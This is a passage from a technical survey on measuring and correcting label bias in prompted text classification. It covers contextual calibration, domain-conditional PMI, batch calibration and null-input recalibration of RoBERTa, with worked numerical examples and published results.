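| 14 | 2.639 | 0.562 | 0.066 | 0.929 |

Variance is the easiest to misread, because its maximum falls as the number of labels grows. A variance of 0.06 with two labels means a prior of about 74% against 26%. With 14 labels, it means that one label has about 95% if the others share the rest equally. Dividing by the maximum gives a form suitable for comparing tasks:

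$$B = \frac{K^2}{K-1}\,\mathrm{Var}(P) = \frac{K\sum_y p_y^2 - 1}{K-1}$$

$B$ is 0 for a uniform prior and 1 when one label has all the probability. In the example it is 0.36. When all labels but one are equally likely, its square root, 0.6, means that the prior is the same as that of a model that picks one label 60% of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly among all four. NumPy divides by $K$ when it computes a variance, but PyTorch divides by $K-1$ by default, which gives 0.09 in the example instead of 0.0675. With PyTorch's default, the maximum variance is $1/K$, and dividing by it gives 0.36 again.

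Normalised values are comparable only within one measure. In the last column of the first table, the same prior scores from 0.28 to 0.60, depending on the formula.

The measures also respond to different faults. Take the prior (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01), which almost rules out one label. Its variance is 0.019, less than a third of the value for (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and its $\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert U)$, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are lower too. But its reversed KL is higher, at 0.60 against 0.43. The suppressed label has log-odds of −3.5 against each of the others, so a classifier may almost never predict that class. A normalised variance can compare the overall unevenness of tasks, but predicting which classes will suffer requires the $K-1$ log-odds against a reference label.

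### Measuring label bias across many tasks

Reif and Schwartz measured label bias on 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten left-to-right models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. They held out 32 examples per task only to measure bias. Fei and colleagues' distance cannot measure how much bias remains after a correction, because it uses the same artificial inputs as the correction.

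They report two measures. BiasScore is the total variation distance between the class-balanced average prediction and equal probabilities. The relative standard deviation (RSD) looks at outcomes, comparing the accuracies on the individual classes with the overall accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RSD} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}(\mathrm{acc}_y - \mathrm{acc})^2}$$

In the earlier worked example with an offset of 2, accuracy was 99.9% on one class and 15.9% on the other, for an RSD of 0.73. On balanced classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 1 with two labels and 1.73 with four, so RSD also needs normalising. With two demonstrations or none, the Llama 2 models had RSDs of at least 0.6, and about 0.9 before instruction tuning (training to follow written requests). Eight demonstrations lowered RSD to about 0.4, and adding more barely lowered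 it further.

Instruction tuning and using a larger model both lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. The measures diverged because BiasScore uses probabilities and RSD uses final answers. A model that gives one label 55% and the other 45% on every text has a BiasScore of only 0.05, yet always gives the same answer. A model can also be right equally often on both classes but much more confident on one, and its BiasScore would then be high even without a skewed prior.

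Reif and Schwartz compared five sets of demonstrations for each task and found that sets that gave lower performance tended to give higher bias. The correlation between performance and bias was −0.74 when they measured bias with RSD and −0.30 with BiasScore. They also looked at 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as A, B, C and D, where bias was usually lower but still substantial, so using arbitrary letters as labels doesn't guarantee an even prior.

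Bhatt and Ivanova apply total variation distance to the predicted labels themselves, which suits balanced test sets. They tested 12 left-to-right models on ten datasets with two to four options and found uneven answers throughout. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 out of a possible 0.5, meaning it gave one of the two answers 91% of the time.

They then tested whether a prior measured in one set-up works in another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Transfers to another dataset with the same type of question succeeded in 200 of 912 cases, to another model in the same family in 105 of 1,008, and to another prompt format in 65 of 624. Neither benchmark includes a masked language model, but the low transfer rates agree with evidence that templates shift the priors of BERT and RoBERTa, so a new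 template needs a new measurement.

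## Correcting the label scores

The simplest way to use a measured label prior is to subtract it from the model's scores, which leaves the model itself unchanged. For each label word $v$, the corrected score is

$$s(v \mid x) = \log P(v \mid x, T) - \log r(v)$$

and the classifier picks the label word with the highest $s$. The reference $r(v)$ estimates the probability that the word gets regardless of the text. With two label words, the correction subtracts the same number, $\log r(v_1) - \log r(v_2)$, from the log-odds of every text. Four published methods fit this formula and differ mainly in how they estimate $r(v)$.

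### One review, four reference points

The example below uses four short film reviews, the template "It was [MASK]." and the label words "great" and "terrible". The scores are invented, and they lean towards "great".

| Review | True class | Share of "great" | Log-odds of "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish." | Positive | 95% | 2.94 |
| "Funny and well acted." | Positive | 90% | 2.20 |
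| "The plot goes nowhere." | Negative | 70% | 0.85 |
| "Two hours I want back." | Negative | 45% | −0.20 |

The model labels three reviews correctly but calls "The plot goes nowhere." positive.

Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, uses as its reference the model's average prediction on three null inputs, "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. If "great" gets 80%, 75% and 85%, the average is 80%, or log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 1.39 lowers the misclassified review's log-odds from 0.85 to −0.54, so its predicted label becomes negative.

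*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It uses one reference prompt, the "domain premise", containing only the words that lead up to the answer. Here that would be the bare template, "It was [MASK].", where "great" gets 85%. For a fixed set of label words, this method is the same as contextual calibration with the empty string as the only null input. It gives an offset of 1.73 and corrected log-odds of −0.89 for the review.

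Hu and colleagues average the model's probabilities over a sample of real texts, without using the texts' labels. If the four reviews serve as the sample, the average for "great" is 75%, which gives an offset of 1.10 and corrected log-odds of −0.25.

A team at Google and the University of Cambridge introduced the fourth method in *Batch Calibration*. It averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities, using the texts being classified. The four log-odds average 1.45, which gives the review a corrected score of −0.60.

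| Method | Reference $r(v)$ | Offset | "The plot goes nowhere." after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same for every label word | 0 | 0.85 (positive) |
| Contextual calibration | Mean of $P(v \mid n, T)$ over null inputs $n$ | 1.39 | −0.54 (negative) |
| Domain-conditional PMI | $P(v \mid T)$ with no text | 1.73 | −0.89 (negative) |
| Hu and colleagues | Mean of $P(v \mid x, T)$ over unlabelled texts | 1.10 | −0.25 (negative) |
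| Batch calibration | Exponential of the mean of $\log P(v \mid x, T)$ over the test texts | 1.45 | −0.60 (negative) |

Fei and colleagues' domain-context estimate, which uses random task words, fits the same formula. All four offsets in the table give the correct labels for all four reviews, as would any offset between 0.85 and 2.20, so a rough estimate is enough when the classes are this far apart.

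The last two methods can give different offsets for the same texts, because confident predictions affect a mean of log-probabilities much more than a mean of probabilities. If the first review's share of "great" rose from 95% to 99.9%, the average probability would rise by about one percentage point, and the offset from 1.10 to 1.17. The average log-odds would rise from 1.45 to 2.44, and batch calibration would then label the second review negative. Larger samples reduce the influence of any single text.

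Zhao and colleagues wrote their correction as a matrix multiplication and an added vector, applied to probabilities because OpenAI's interface didn't return logits. They also tried subtracting the null-input probabilities (the priors) instead of dividing by them. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, both versions pick the first label exactly when its probability exceeds its prior. With three or more labels they can disagree. Suppose the priors are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model gives a text 70%, 15% and 15%. Subtraction picks the first label (+10 points, against +5 for the third), while division picks the third (1.5 times its prior, against 1.17 for the first). Division worked better for classification, but subtraction worked better when the model chose among all 50,000 or so tokens, probably because dividing by a tiny prior magnifies small errors.

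### Synonyms that share the probability

A label word can have a low prior because other words express the same idea. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the best of the listed options is "whirlpool bath". A language model can also give probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. That probability is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", which may then score below a wrong option.

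A model's bias toward some label words can make it choose the wrong label. Suppose that a model gives "great" half of its probability for positive words, but gives "terrible" only 10% of its probability for negative words, because the rest is split among "bad", "awful", "boring" and others. If a review gets 70% for negative words and 30% for positive ones, "terrible" scores 7% and "great" 15%, so the model wrongly labels the review positive. If the model gives each group 50% when there is no review, the prior is 5% for "terrible" and 25% for "great". Dividing each score by its prior gives 1.4 for "terrible" and 0.6 for "great", so the review is correctly labeled negative.

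In general, let $c$ be the idea and $\sigma_v$ the share of its probability that goes to word $v$. Then

$$\frac{P(v \mid x, T)}{P(v \mid T)} = \frac{\sigma_v\,P(c \mid x, T)}{\sigma_v\,P(c \mid T)} = \frac{P(c \mid x, T)}{P(c \mid T)}$$

The correction cancels a label word's share of its class's probability only if that share is the same with and without the input text. If a review makes "boring" the obvious negative word, "terrible" loses probability for that review but not for others, so a fixed offset can't correct the loss.

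Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. In the standard version, the model scores two endings to "The man broke his toe because". In a flipped version, the two endings become alternative beginnings, and the model scores the same words, "the man broke his toe", after each one, so the answers don't compete. Averaged over eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, accuracy was 71.9% with raw probabilities, 72.7% in the flipped version and 74.8% with domain-conditional PMI. They see the flipped results as evidence that competition causes the errors, but the support is weak because removing the competition gained less than one point on average. Flipping also changes the wording, which may have lowered accuracy.

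### What the correction does for RoBERTa

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on masked models. They used RoBERTa-large to classify news, encyclopedia entries, questions and two kinds of review, with four templates for each of the five datasets and 200 unlabelled texts for the reference. With one label word per class and no training, the correction raised the average score from 70.7 to 79.0. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every text has one label, so the correction removed 28% of the errors. The classes are equally common in all five datasets, and the correction should work best under that condition.

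Fewer texts would have been enough, since about 50 gave a satisfactory estimate in a separate test. The empty template worked well as a reference when there were few classes, but real texts were clearly better when there were many.

The correction matters more when each class has many label words. Hu and colleagues took their word lists from a public knowledge base and sentiment dictionaries, and averaged the words' scores. These larger sets scored 67.8 on average without correction, worse than a single word per class, and 81.5 with it.

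An example with two words per class shows why (the numbers are invented). A report on a cycling race should go to Sports:

| Class | Word | Prior | Probability for this report | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | sports | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Sports | cycling | 0.01% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Business | business | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Business | trade | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8 |

The raw averages are 0.85% for Sports and 1.2% for Business, so the report gets the wrong label. "Cycling" became 20 times as likely, which is strong evidence, but it barely affects an average of raw probabilities. After division, the averages are 10.75 for Sports and 0.9 for Business.

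Hu and colleagues justify the division with Bayes' rule. If the class depends on the text only through the word in the blank, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{v} P(y \mid v)\,P(v \mid x) = \sum_{v} \frac{P(v \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(v)}\,P(v \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the label words of class $y$. With equally common classes, $P(y)$ is a constant that doesn't affect the choice. Each word's probability is divided by its prior and multiplied by $P(v \mid y)$, which measures how typical the word is of the class.

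Dividing by the prior can also give a very rare word a huge ratio because of a tiny error in its prior. Hu and colleagues therefore discarded the half of the words with the lowest priors. They also discarded words whose probabilities rose and fell with those of other classes' names. For example, "physiology" was a word for Science but might also score highly in a sports story. Together, these two filters raised the average from 81.5 to 82.6, a much smaller gain than the almost 14 points added by the prior correction.

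### Why few-shot training can do without it

Hu and colleagues left the correction out when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on labelled examples. They assumed that training alone would bring the label words' probabilities to the right level, which is plausible because training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If the model favours "great" on every review, the loss is high on every negative training example, and reducing this bias is one of the easiest ways to lower it. A balanced training set has as many negative examples as positive ones, so training pushes the average prediction towards an even split.

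They checked the assumption by putting the correction and the frequency filter back:

| Labelled examples per class | Average score without correction | Average score with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| 20 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The correction made almost no difference, even with one example per class. This result applies to the large sets of label words used in the experiments and to training that updates the whole model, not to demonstrations in a prompt.

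### Gains and losses in left-to-right models

The other three methods come from work on left-to-right models, where results without demonstrations are mixed. Zhao and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies for contextual calibration include some large losses:

| Dataset | Task | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-3 175B before | GPT-3 175B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 news topics | 44.0% | 60.0% | 43.9% | 73.9% |
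| TREC | 6 types of question | 24.0% | 37.3% | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative review | 60.0% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| DBPedia | 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 64.3% | 58.3% | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 51.0% | 48.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| CB | The same, with a neutral option | 44.6% | 17.9% | 30.4% | 48.2% |

The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy on five of the six datasets and left it unchanged on RTE. It lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three datasets, including both sentence-pair tasks, but raised it on all six when the prompt included four demonstrations.

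Contextual calibration helped even when the null input was arbitrary. In one test on AG News, GPT-3 scored 48.5% without correction and between 57.3% and 66.5% with nine different null inputs, including random strings of letters. "The" and "abc" were among the worst. Zhao and colleagues also used labelled validation data to find the best possible scaling of the four label probabilities, and contextual calibration came close to it. On that dataset, at least, a better estimate of the offsets would have helped little.

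Correcting the label scores helps a bad template more than a good one. With their own AG News prompt, Holtzman and colleagues got 75.4% accuracy from GPT-3 175B with raw probabilities and 74.7% with domain-conditional PMI. Zhao and colleagues' prompt scored 31 points lower with raw probabilities but reached 73.9% after correction. The two prompts probably differed mostly in their offsets, as Hu and colleagues' RoBERTa templates seem to have.

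Holtzman and colleagues' method scored best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of their 16 tests, depending on the model. Many of the tests were multiple-choice questions with different answers each time, so they had no fixed set of label words. Domain-conditional PMI can still correct the answer scores because the correction needs only the probability of each answer after the domain premise.

### Two texts in one prompt

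A null input is hard to construct for tasks that compare two texts. In QNLI, for example, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Contextual calibration replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A", which makes them identical. *Batch Calibration* argues that a model may reasonably treat identical texts as a match. If so, the higher score for "entailment" on this prompt is partly correct, and subtracting it pushes predictions for real pairs towards the other label.

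*Batch Calibration* tested the methods on 13 datasets, most of them with two or more texts per item, using Google's PaLM 2 models. With one demonstration per class, the small model scored 81.2% on QNLI without correction and 56.9% with contextual calibration. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts raised the score to 65.6%, still below the uncorrected score, perhaps because the model found accidental relations between the random words and the demonstrations. Batch calibration avoids this problem because its reference comes from real pairs, some of which match and some of which don't. It scored 82.5%.

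This argument doesn't hold for every model. On the same task, contextual calibration raised the large PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%, though batch calibration raised it to 87.9%. Over all 13 datasets, the averages were:

| Model and prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random task words | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, no demonstrations | 63.0% | 59.4% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
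| PaLM 2-S, one per class | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, one per class | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration gained about eight points with the small model when the prompt contained demonstrations, but only one point without them. Most of the bias it removed must therefore have come from the demonstrations, so the one-point gain is the better guide to pre-training bias. The experiments did not include a masked language model, but the reasoning about identical texts should apply to one, since "Yes" is also a sensible word for the blank in "N/A? [MASK], N/A."

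Batch calibration also makes the choice of label words matter less. On RTE, the small model averaged 71.4% over ten pairs of label words (some of them emoji) without correction and 81.2% with it. The worst pair still scored only 70.0% after correction, so at least one pair had a problem besides the offset.

### When the classes are not equally common

All four methods assume that the classes are equally common. When they are not, references taken from real texts can harm classification the most, because they also reflect how common each class is.

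The earlier worked example, with an offset of 2 and evidence centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, shows the size of the effect. Suppose 90% of the texts belong to the favoured class:

| Correction | Amount subtracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.5% |
| A perfect null input | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| The average log-odds of the test texts | 2.8 | 61.8% |
| The best possible offset | 0.9 | 93.0% |

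The average log-odds are 2.8 because the class mix adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 to the true offset of 2.

PaLM 2's zero-shot results fit this pattern. Batch calibration lowered the small model's accuracy on four datasets: CB (85.7% to 67.9%), BoolQ (86.5% to 84.0%) and two paraphrase-detection datasets (69.1% to 65.0% and 60.2% to 56.2%). All four have classes of unequal size. Only about 9% of CB's items are neutral, and 62% of BoolQ's yes/no questions have the same answer. On the other nine datasets, batch calibration never lowered accuracy by more than 0.01 points. These are single runs, and CB's test set has only 56 items, so the 18-point drop there amounts to ten items.

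Holtzman and colleagues' correction also failed on BoolQ, where it lowered GPT-3 2.7B's score from 58.5% with raw probabilities to 53.5%. Always giving the answer with the higher prior, regardless of the question, scored 62.2% because that answer was more often correct. The questions were too hard for the model, so the correction removed a useful bias and left the model little evidence for choosing an answer.

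A variant of batch calibration uses labelled data to set the strength of the correction. It multiplies the reference by a number $\gamma$ before subtracting it, so $\gamma = 0$ means no correction and $\gamma = 1$ means the full one. In the worked example, the best value would be 0.9/2.8, or about 0.32. With $\gamma$ chosen using 128 labelled examples per class, PaLM 2-S's average over the 13 datasets rose from 74.3% to 75.3%. CB and one of the paraphrase sets gained most (8.9 and 5.7 points), as expected if unequal class frequencies were the problem. That many labelled examples are also enough to estimate the class frequencies directly or to fine-tune a model.

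### How many texts a batch needs

Batch calibration needs the test texts before it can label any. With one text, the reference equals the text's own scores, so every label gets a corrected score of zero. The estimate of the reference improves quickly as texts are added. In the worked example with balanced classes, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.41 across all texts, so the average of 10 texts is typically off by 0.45 and the average of 50 by 0.2. These errors lower accuracy from 84.1% to about 81.8% with 10 texts and 83.7% with 50. This agrees with the experiments, in which about 10 texts were enough for PaLM 2 and about 50 for RoBERTa.

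For texts that arrive one at a time, *Batch Calibration* suggests a running average that each new group of texts updates. A text's label then depends on the texts before it, so the same message could get different labels on different days. If complaints to a bank became more common, the running average would rise and the correction would hide part of the increase. Hu and colleagues' fixed sample avoids both problems as long as the texts stay similar to the sample. They also noted that the texts to be classified could serve as the sample, which is essentially batch calibration with an average of probabilities.

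### Label words of several tokens

The formula assumes that the model gives each label a probability directly, so labels that the tokenizer splits need an extra rule. A left-to-right model scores "very negative" by multiplying the probability of "very" by the probability of "negative" after "very". Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so long labels tend to score lower. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* calls this effect label length bias. When classifying questions by topic, Llama 3.1 8B predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

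The usual way to correct the bias against long labels is to take the $n$-th root of the probability of a label with $n$ tokens, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This can favour long labels instead. Suppose the tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 2%, 90% and 95%, each given the tokens before it. Their product is 1.7%, but its cube root is 25.8%, which would beat a one-token label with 10%. The last two tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict from the first, not because they fit the text.

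The paper's own method, normalised contextual calibration, takes the root and then divides by the label's prior on null inputs. The division should cancel the advantage of predictable endings, because those endings are just as predictable after a null input. With five demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 over eight datasets averaged 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with the root alone and 63.5 with both steps. The method lowered macro-F1 on AG News (83.8 to 78.0) and on five-level film reviews (42.3 to 38.2). The researchers conclude that these two tasks didn't need the correction, because they have so few classes that the five demonstrations showed every label.

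Contextual calibration without the root averaged only 15.4 in the same comparison. This is surprising because domain-conditional PMI also divides the probability of a whole answer by its prior, and it works well on long answers. On a science quiz, it raised GPT-3 175B from 33.2% to 58.0%. The low average may come from a mismatch in the paper's setup. Its formula has the length-adjusted probability in the numerator, but a footnote gives the unadjusted product as the prior for this baseline. If the code combined the two, a label of three tokens with 10% each would score 0.1/0.001 = 100 on a text that carried no information, while a one-token label with 10% would score 1. The longest labels would then be chosen almost every time. The low average is therefore weak evidence against dividing by the prior, but the example shows that the probability and the prior need the same length adjustment.

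Each blank in a masked language model's prompt holds one token, so a label word that the tokenizer splits into pieces is hard to score. When Hu and colleagues allowed only one-token words, instead of averaging the pieces of longer ones, RoBERTa's zero-shot average stayed at 82.6. They still had more than 100 label words after filtering, so a few badly scored ones would hardly matter. With one word per class, no other words can offset a bad score, and the safest choice is a word that the tokenizer keeps whole. Several blanks in a row would allow longer labels, but the number of blanks would give the model information about the label's length. Each label would also need its own prompt and its own reference with the same number of blanks.

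## Recalibrating the model with null inputs

He et al. correct the bias inside the model instead of subtracting a label prior from its scores. They train RoBERTa very briefly on null inputs, so that the label words get more equal probabilities when the text carries no information, and then classify real texts with the usual formula. They chose this approach because output corrections leave the model's internal bias unchanged and might fail after fine-tuning, since earlier researchers had tested them mainly on models with fixed parameters.

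### The procedure

For zero-shot classification of AG News, the procedure is:

1. Ask GPT-4 for null inputs until there are 1,000 different ones. The same 1,000 serve every task.
2. Score each one by how naturally the template follows it, and drop the 200 with the lowest scores.
3. Put the 32 with the highest scores into the template, as in "An empty sentence. It is about [MASK]."
4. Run RoBERTa on these 32 prompts and compute the probabilities of "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Technology" for each.
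5. Compute a loss that measures how far the probabilities are from 25% each.
6. Change the model's bias parameters by one step of gradient descent on this loss, then stop.

BERT-large computes the scores in step 2 using next-sentence prediction, a task that RoBERTa's developers dropped. Each score is the estimated probability that "It is about [MASK]." follows the null input. It is 0.9996 for "This is an example sentence.", 0.027 for "123abc" and 0.0008 for a row of slashes. In aspect-level sentiment tasks, the template changes with the aspect word, which would change the ranking, so He and colleagues skip the filter and keep all 1,000 inputs.

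The filter helps a little. On the five datasets without aspects, average zero-shot accuracy was 48.4% with randomly chosen null inputs and 49.5% with the best-scoring ones. The standard deviation over five runs on Subj also fell from 3.2 to 0.8 points.

Every template and set of label words needs its own update, because the loss depends on both.

### A loss with two terms

Let $P_i$ be the label-word probabilities for null input $i$, $\bar P$ their average over a batch of $N$ inputs, and $U$ the even distribution. The loss is

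$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_i)}_{\text{per-input term}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \bar P)}_{\text{batch term}}$$

In the earlier invented example, the three null inputs gave "Technology" 80%, 70% and 60%. Their divergences are 0.74, 0.50 and 0.27, which average to a per-input term of 0.50. The average prior gives "Technology" 70% and each of the other classes 10%, for a batch term of 0.43. The two terms sum to a loss of 0.93.

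The batch term can reach zero even if the model favours different words on different null inputs, as long as these biases cancel out. The per-input term reaches zero only if the model gives even probabilities for every null input. He et al. include the batch term for stability and because the goal is an even average.

For a single null input, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P)$ with respect to the logit of word $v$ is $p_v - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of label words. With "Technology" at 70% and the other three words at 10% each, the gradient is +0.45 for "Technology" and −0.15 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of "Technology" and raises the other three, and the gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach 25%.

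He and colleagues use gradient descent to apply this push only to the model's bias parameters. RoBERTa-large has roughly 320,000 of these among its 355 million parameters. About 50,000 are the per-word constants in the output layer, and nearly all the rest are in the 24 transformer layers. He and colleagues reason that the other parameters, the weights, may hold knowledge the model needs for predicting words, and that changing them risks damaging it. The restriction also saves storage, since the bias parameters for one task take up about 1.3 megabytes, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

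### Why training longer erases information

The expected cross-entropy loss on null inputs with uniformly random class labels equals the per-input term plus $\log K$. Since $\log K$ is constant, training on either loss moves the parameters in the same direction on average. Long training on random labels produces a model that ignores the text.

In the invented example, a harmless correction, subtracting one fixed offset per label word, would cut the per-input term from 0.50 to about 0.06 and the batch term to almost zero. No fixed offset can remove the remaining 0.06, because the model still favours different words on different null inputs after the shift. Training can reduce it further only by making the label scores respond less to wording, and the model relies on that response to classify real texts.

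He and colleagues saw the same pattern in RoBERTa-large. With a suitable learning rate, accuracy rose during the first batch or first few batches, then fell and became erratic. They therefore stop after one batch for zero-shot classification, although a few more would have improved accuracy on some tasks. One batch makes the label prior more even but not uniform.

When a task comes with labelled examples, they train for longer and save the version of the model that scores best on those examples, which are later reused for fine-tuning. Because a good stopping point is easy to miss with so few examples, they also save the version trained on one batch.

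### Results on RoBERTa-large

He and colleagues compared three versions of RoBERTa-large on eight datasets: the original model, the original with an output correction, and the updated model. The few-shot experiments used 16 labelled examples per class. The averages combine accuracy on five datasets with weighted F1 on the three aspect-level ones.

| Set-up | No correction | Output correction | Null-input update |
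|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.3 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 55.5 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations | 78.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the update scored 9.7 and 9.1 points higher than the original model, and 2.9 and 4.4 points higher than the output correction. One dataset of tweets accounted for 4.0 of the 9.7 points. Two other zero-shot methods that He and colleagues reran, NSP-BERT and Perplection, averaged 47.1 and 48.4, so the output correction was the next best method.

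After fine-tuning, the gain shrank to about two points, but the updated model still scored higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and set-up. Fine-tuning itself made a much larger difference, raising the original model from 44.3 to 77.1.

The output correction lowered the fine-tuned scores by 2.3 and 3.0 points. He and colleagues suspect that it fails because it changes nothing inside the model. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on balanced examples already evens out the label prior on real texts. The model's output for an artificial string may then no longer measure that prior, in which case dividing by it adds an error. Hu and colleagues, who took their reference from 200 real texts, found that correcting a fine-tuned model did no harm.

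### What the controls rule out

Updating the whole model instead of its bias parameters gave similar results in three of the four set-ups:

| Set-up | Whole model | Bias parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.9 | 54.0 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning with demonstrations | 80.2 | 80.0 |

More than half of the zero-shot difference comes from Subj, where the whole-model update scored 53.3% and the bias-only update 62.7%. The main benefit of restricting the update is therefore efficiency, with some protection against poor zero-shot results.

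He and colleagues attribute the zero-shot difference to better preserved language modelling. They measured this with pseudo-perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts each word of a text when that word is hidden. For each of the eight tasks, they made a whole-model update and a bias-only update and tested both on three collections of ordinary text. The whole-model updates raised pseudo-perplexity in 23 of 24 cases, by at most about 3%. The bias-only updates raised it in 12 cases and lowered it in 12, by at most about 1%.

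Both effects are small, and we can't infer much about classification from either. Pseudo-perplexity averages over thousands of ordinary words, so it would barely change even if an update damaged how the model's predictions for four label words depend on the text.

In another check, He and colleagues made an update for one task and tested the model on the other seven. Scores fell by less than two points in the worst case, and they rose between sentiment tasks, which share label words. On the tweets, the update made for that task gained 32.0 points, and an update made for movie reviews gained 27.2. The movie-review update used no aspect words, so most of the gain on tweets came from evening out "terrible", "okay" and "great" themselves, which leaves about five points for associations between particular aspects and sentiments.

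Randomly disturbing the parameters accounts for only a small part of the two-point gain after fine-tuning. An earlier method, NoisyTune, adds random noise to a pre-trained model before fine-tuning, which often improves results. In the two fine-tuning set-ups, NoisyTune averaged 77.6 and 78.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points above no correction. The null-input update gained 2.2 and 1.9 points.

The update also raised the scores of other models:

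| Model | Updated parameters | Zero-shot, before | Zero-shot, after | Two-shot, before | Two-shot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Bias only | 44.6 | 51.8 | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL | Bias only | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Whole model | 44.0 | 50.6 | 54.6 | 62.0 |

Llama 2 has no bias parameters, so He and colleagues had to update the whole model. Training only for even label probabilities evidently helps in quite different architectures. But He and colleagues did not compare their method with an output correction on the two left-to-right models. Their results there show that removing the prior helps, as was already known from output corrections, but not whether removing it inside the model works better.

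### Tuning on the test data

For the zero-shot scores, He and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of batches by measuring accuracy on the entire test set after every batch, for several learning rates. They settled on 0.001 and a single batch. Smaller learning rates gave smaller gains, and larger ones lowered accuracy. The scores are therefore zero-shot only in the sense that the model never trained on labelled examples. Someone with a new task and no labels could not repeat the search. The training loss would not help them choose the settings either, because a model minimises it by giving even probabilities to every null input, however badly it classifies real texts.

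Overfitting to the test sets is probably limited, because all eight datasets share the same settings. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 also gained about seven points each with settings chosen on RoBERTa, so they carry over to other models. It is less clear whether they carry over to other tasks, since these tests used the same eight datasets.

The comparison with the output correction is affected more, because searching over learning rates and batch sizes on test data favours recalibration, and the output correction has no such settings to tune. The 2.9-point lead is small enough for this to matter. In the few-shot experiments, saving two updated versions also gives recalibration two starting points, while the uncorrected model has one.

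He and colleagues acknowledge the problem with stopping. They describe one batch as a conservative choice and hope to find a more rigorous rule.

### The place of the correction or the quality of the estimate

The two methods also estimate the prior differently. The output correction divides by the label probabilities for hand-written strings from the task's domain, while the update uses 32 null inputs in zero-shot use and up to 1,000 otherwise. He and colleagues report that the output correction's results varied more between runs, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the choice of string. This criticism concerns the estimate, so it would apply equally to a bad estimate used inside the model, and a better estimate might fix the problem at the output.

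Fei and colleagues' zero-shot test on RoBERTa-large shows how much the bias estimate matters. Replacing placeholders with random words from the task's texts raised the average score of their output correction by more than ten points, several times the 2.9-point gap between the null-input update and its rival. The datasets and metrics differ, so these figures can't be used to rank their correction against the null-input update.

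Training only the label words' own constants in the output layer (four numbers for AG News), with the same null inputs, template and loss, would test whether the full method does more than correct the output. The update would then be an output correction with offsets learned in training, and any advantage of the full method over this version would come from the other 320,000 or so constants. He and colleagues did not report this test, or the simpler one of dividing the original model's probabilities by its average probabilities on the same null inputs.

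The closest method came two years later, when Guo and Yuan used null prompts to compute a fixed offset without changing any parameters. It repaired the same 16 cases of label collapse as contextual calibration, so the more elaborate null inputs gave no better reference than "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. If that held for RoBERTa too, better null inputs would explain little of the update's lead, and the change to the parameters would explain more of it.

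That inference is weak because Guo and Yuan's prompts contained demonstrations, which add their own bias, and their models have 8 to 9 billion parameters. Guo and Yuan also recorded only whether balance returned, which hides small differences between estimates. No independent group appears to have repeated the parameter update itself.

In BERT, the preference arises mostly at the end, where the prediction layer adds the word-frequency preference. This weakens the argument for correcting inside the model. Newer models vary. Guo and Yuan used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the states of earlier layers. In Llama 3 and the diffusion model iLLaDA, the log-odds between label words stayed near zero through the middle layers and grew only in the last few. In LLaDA, some label pairs already showed a large difference at the embeddings, before the first transformer layer.

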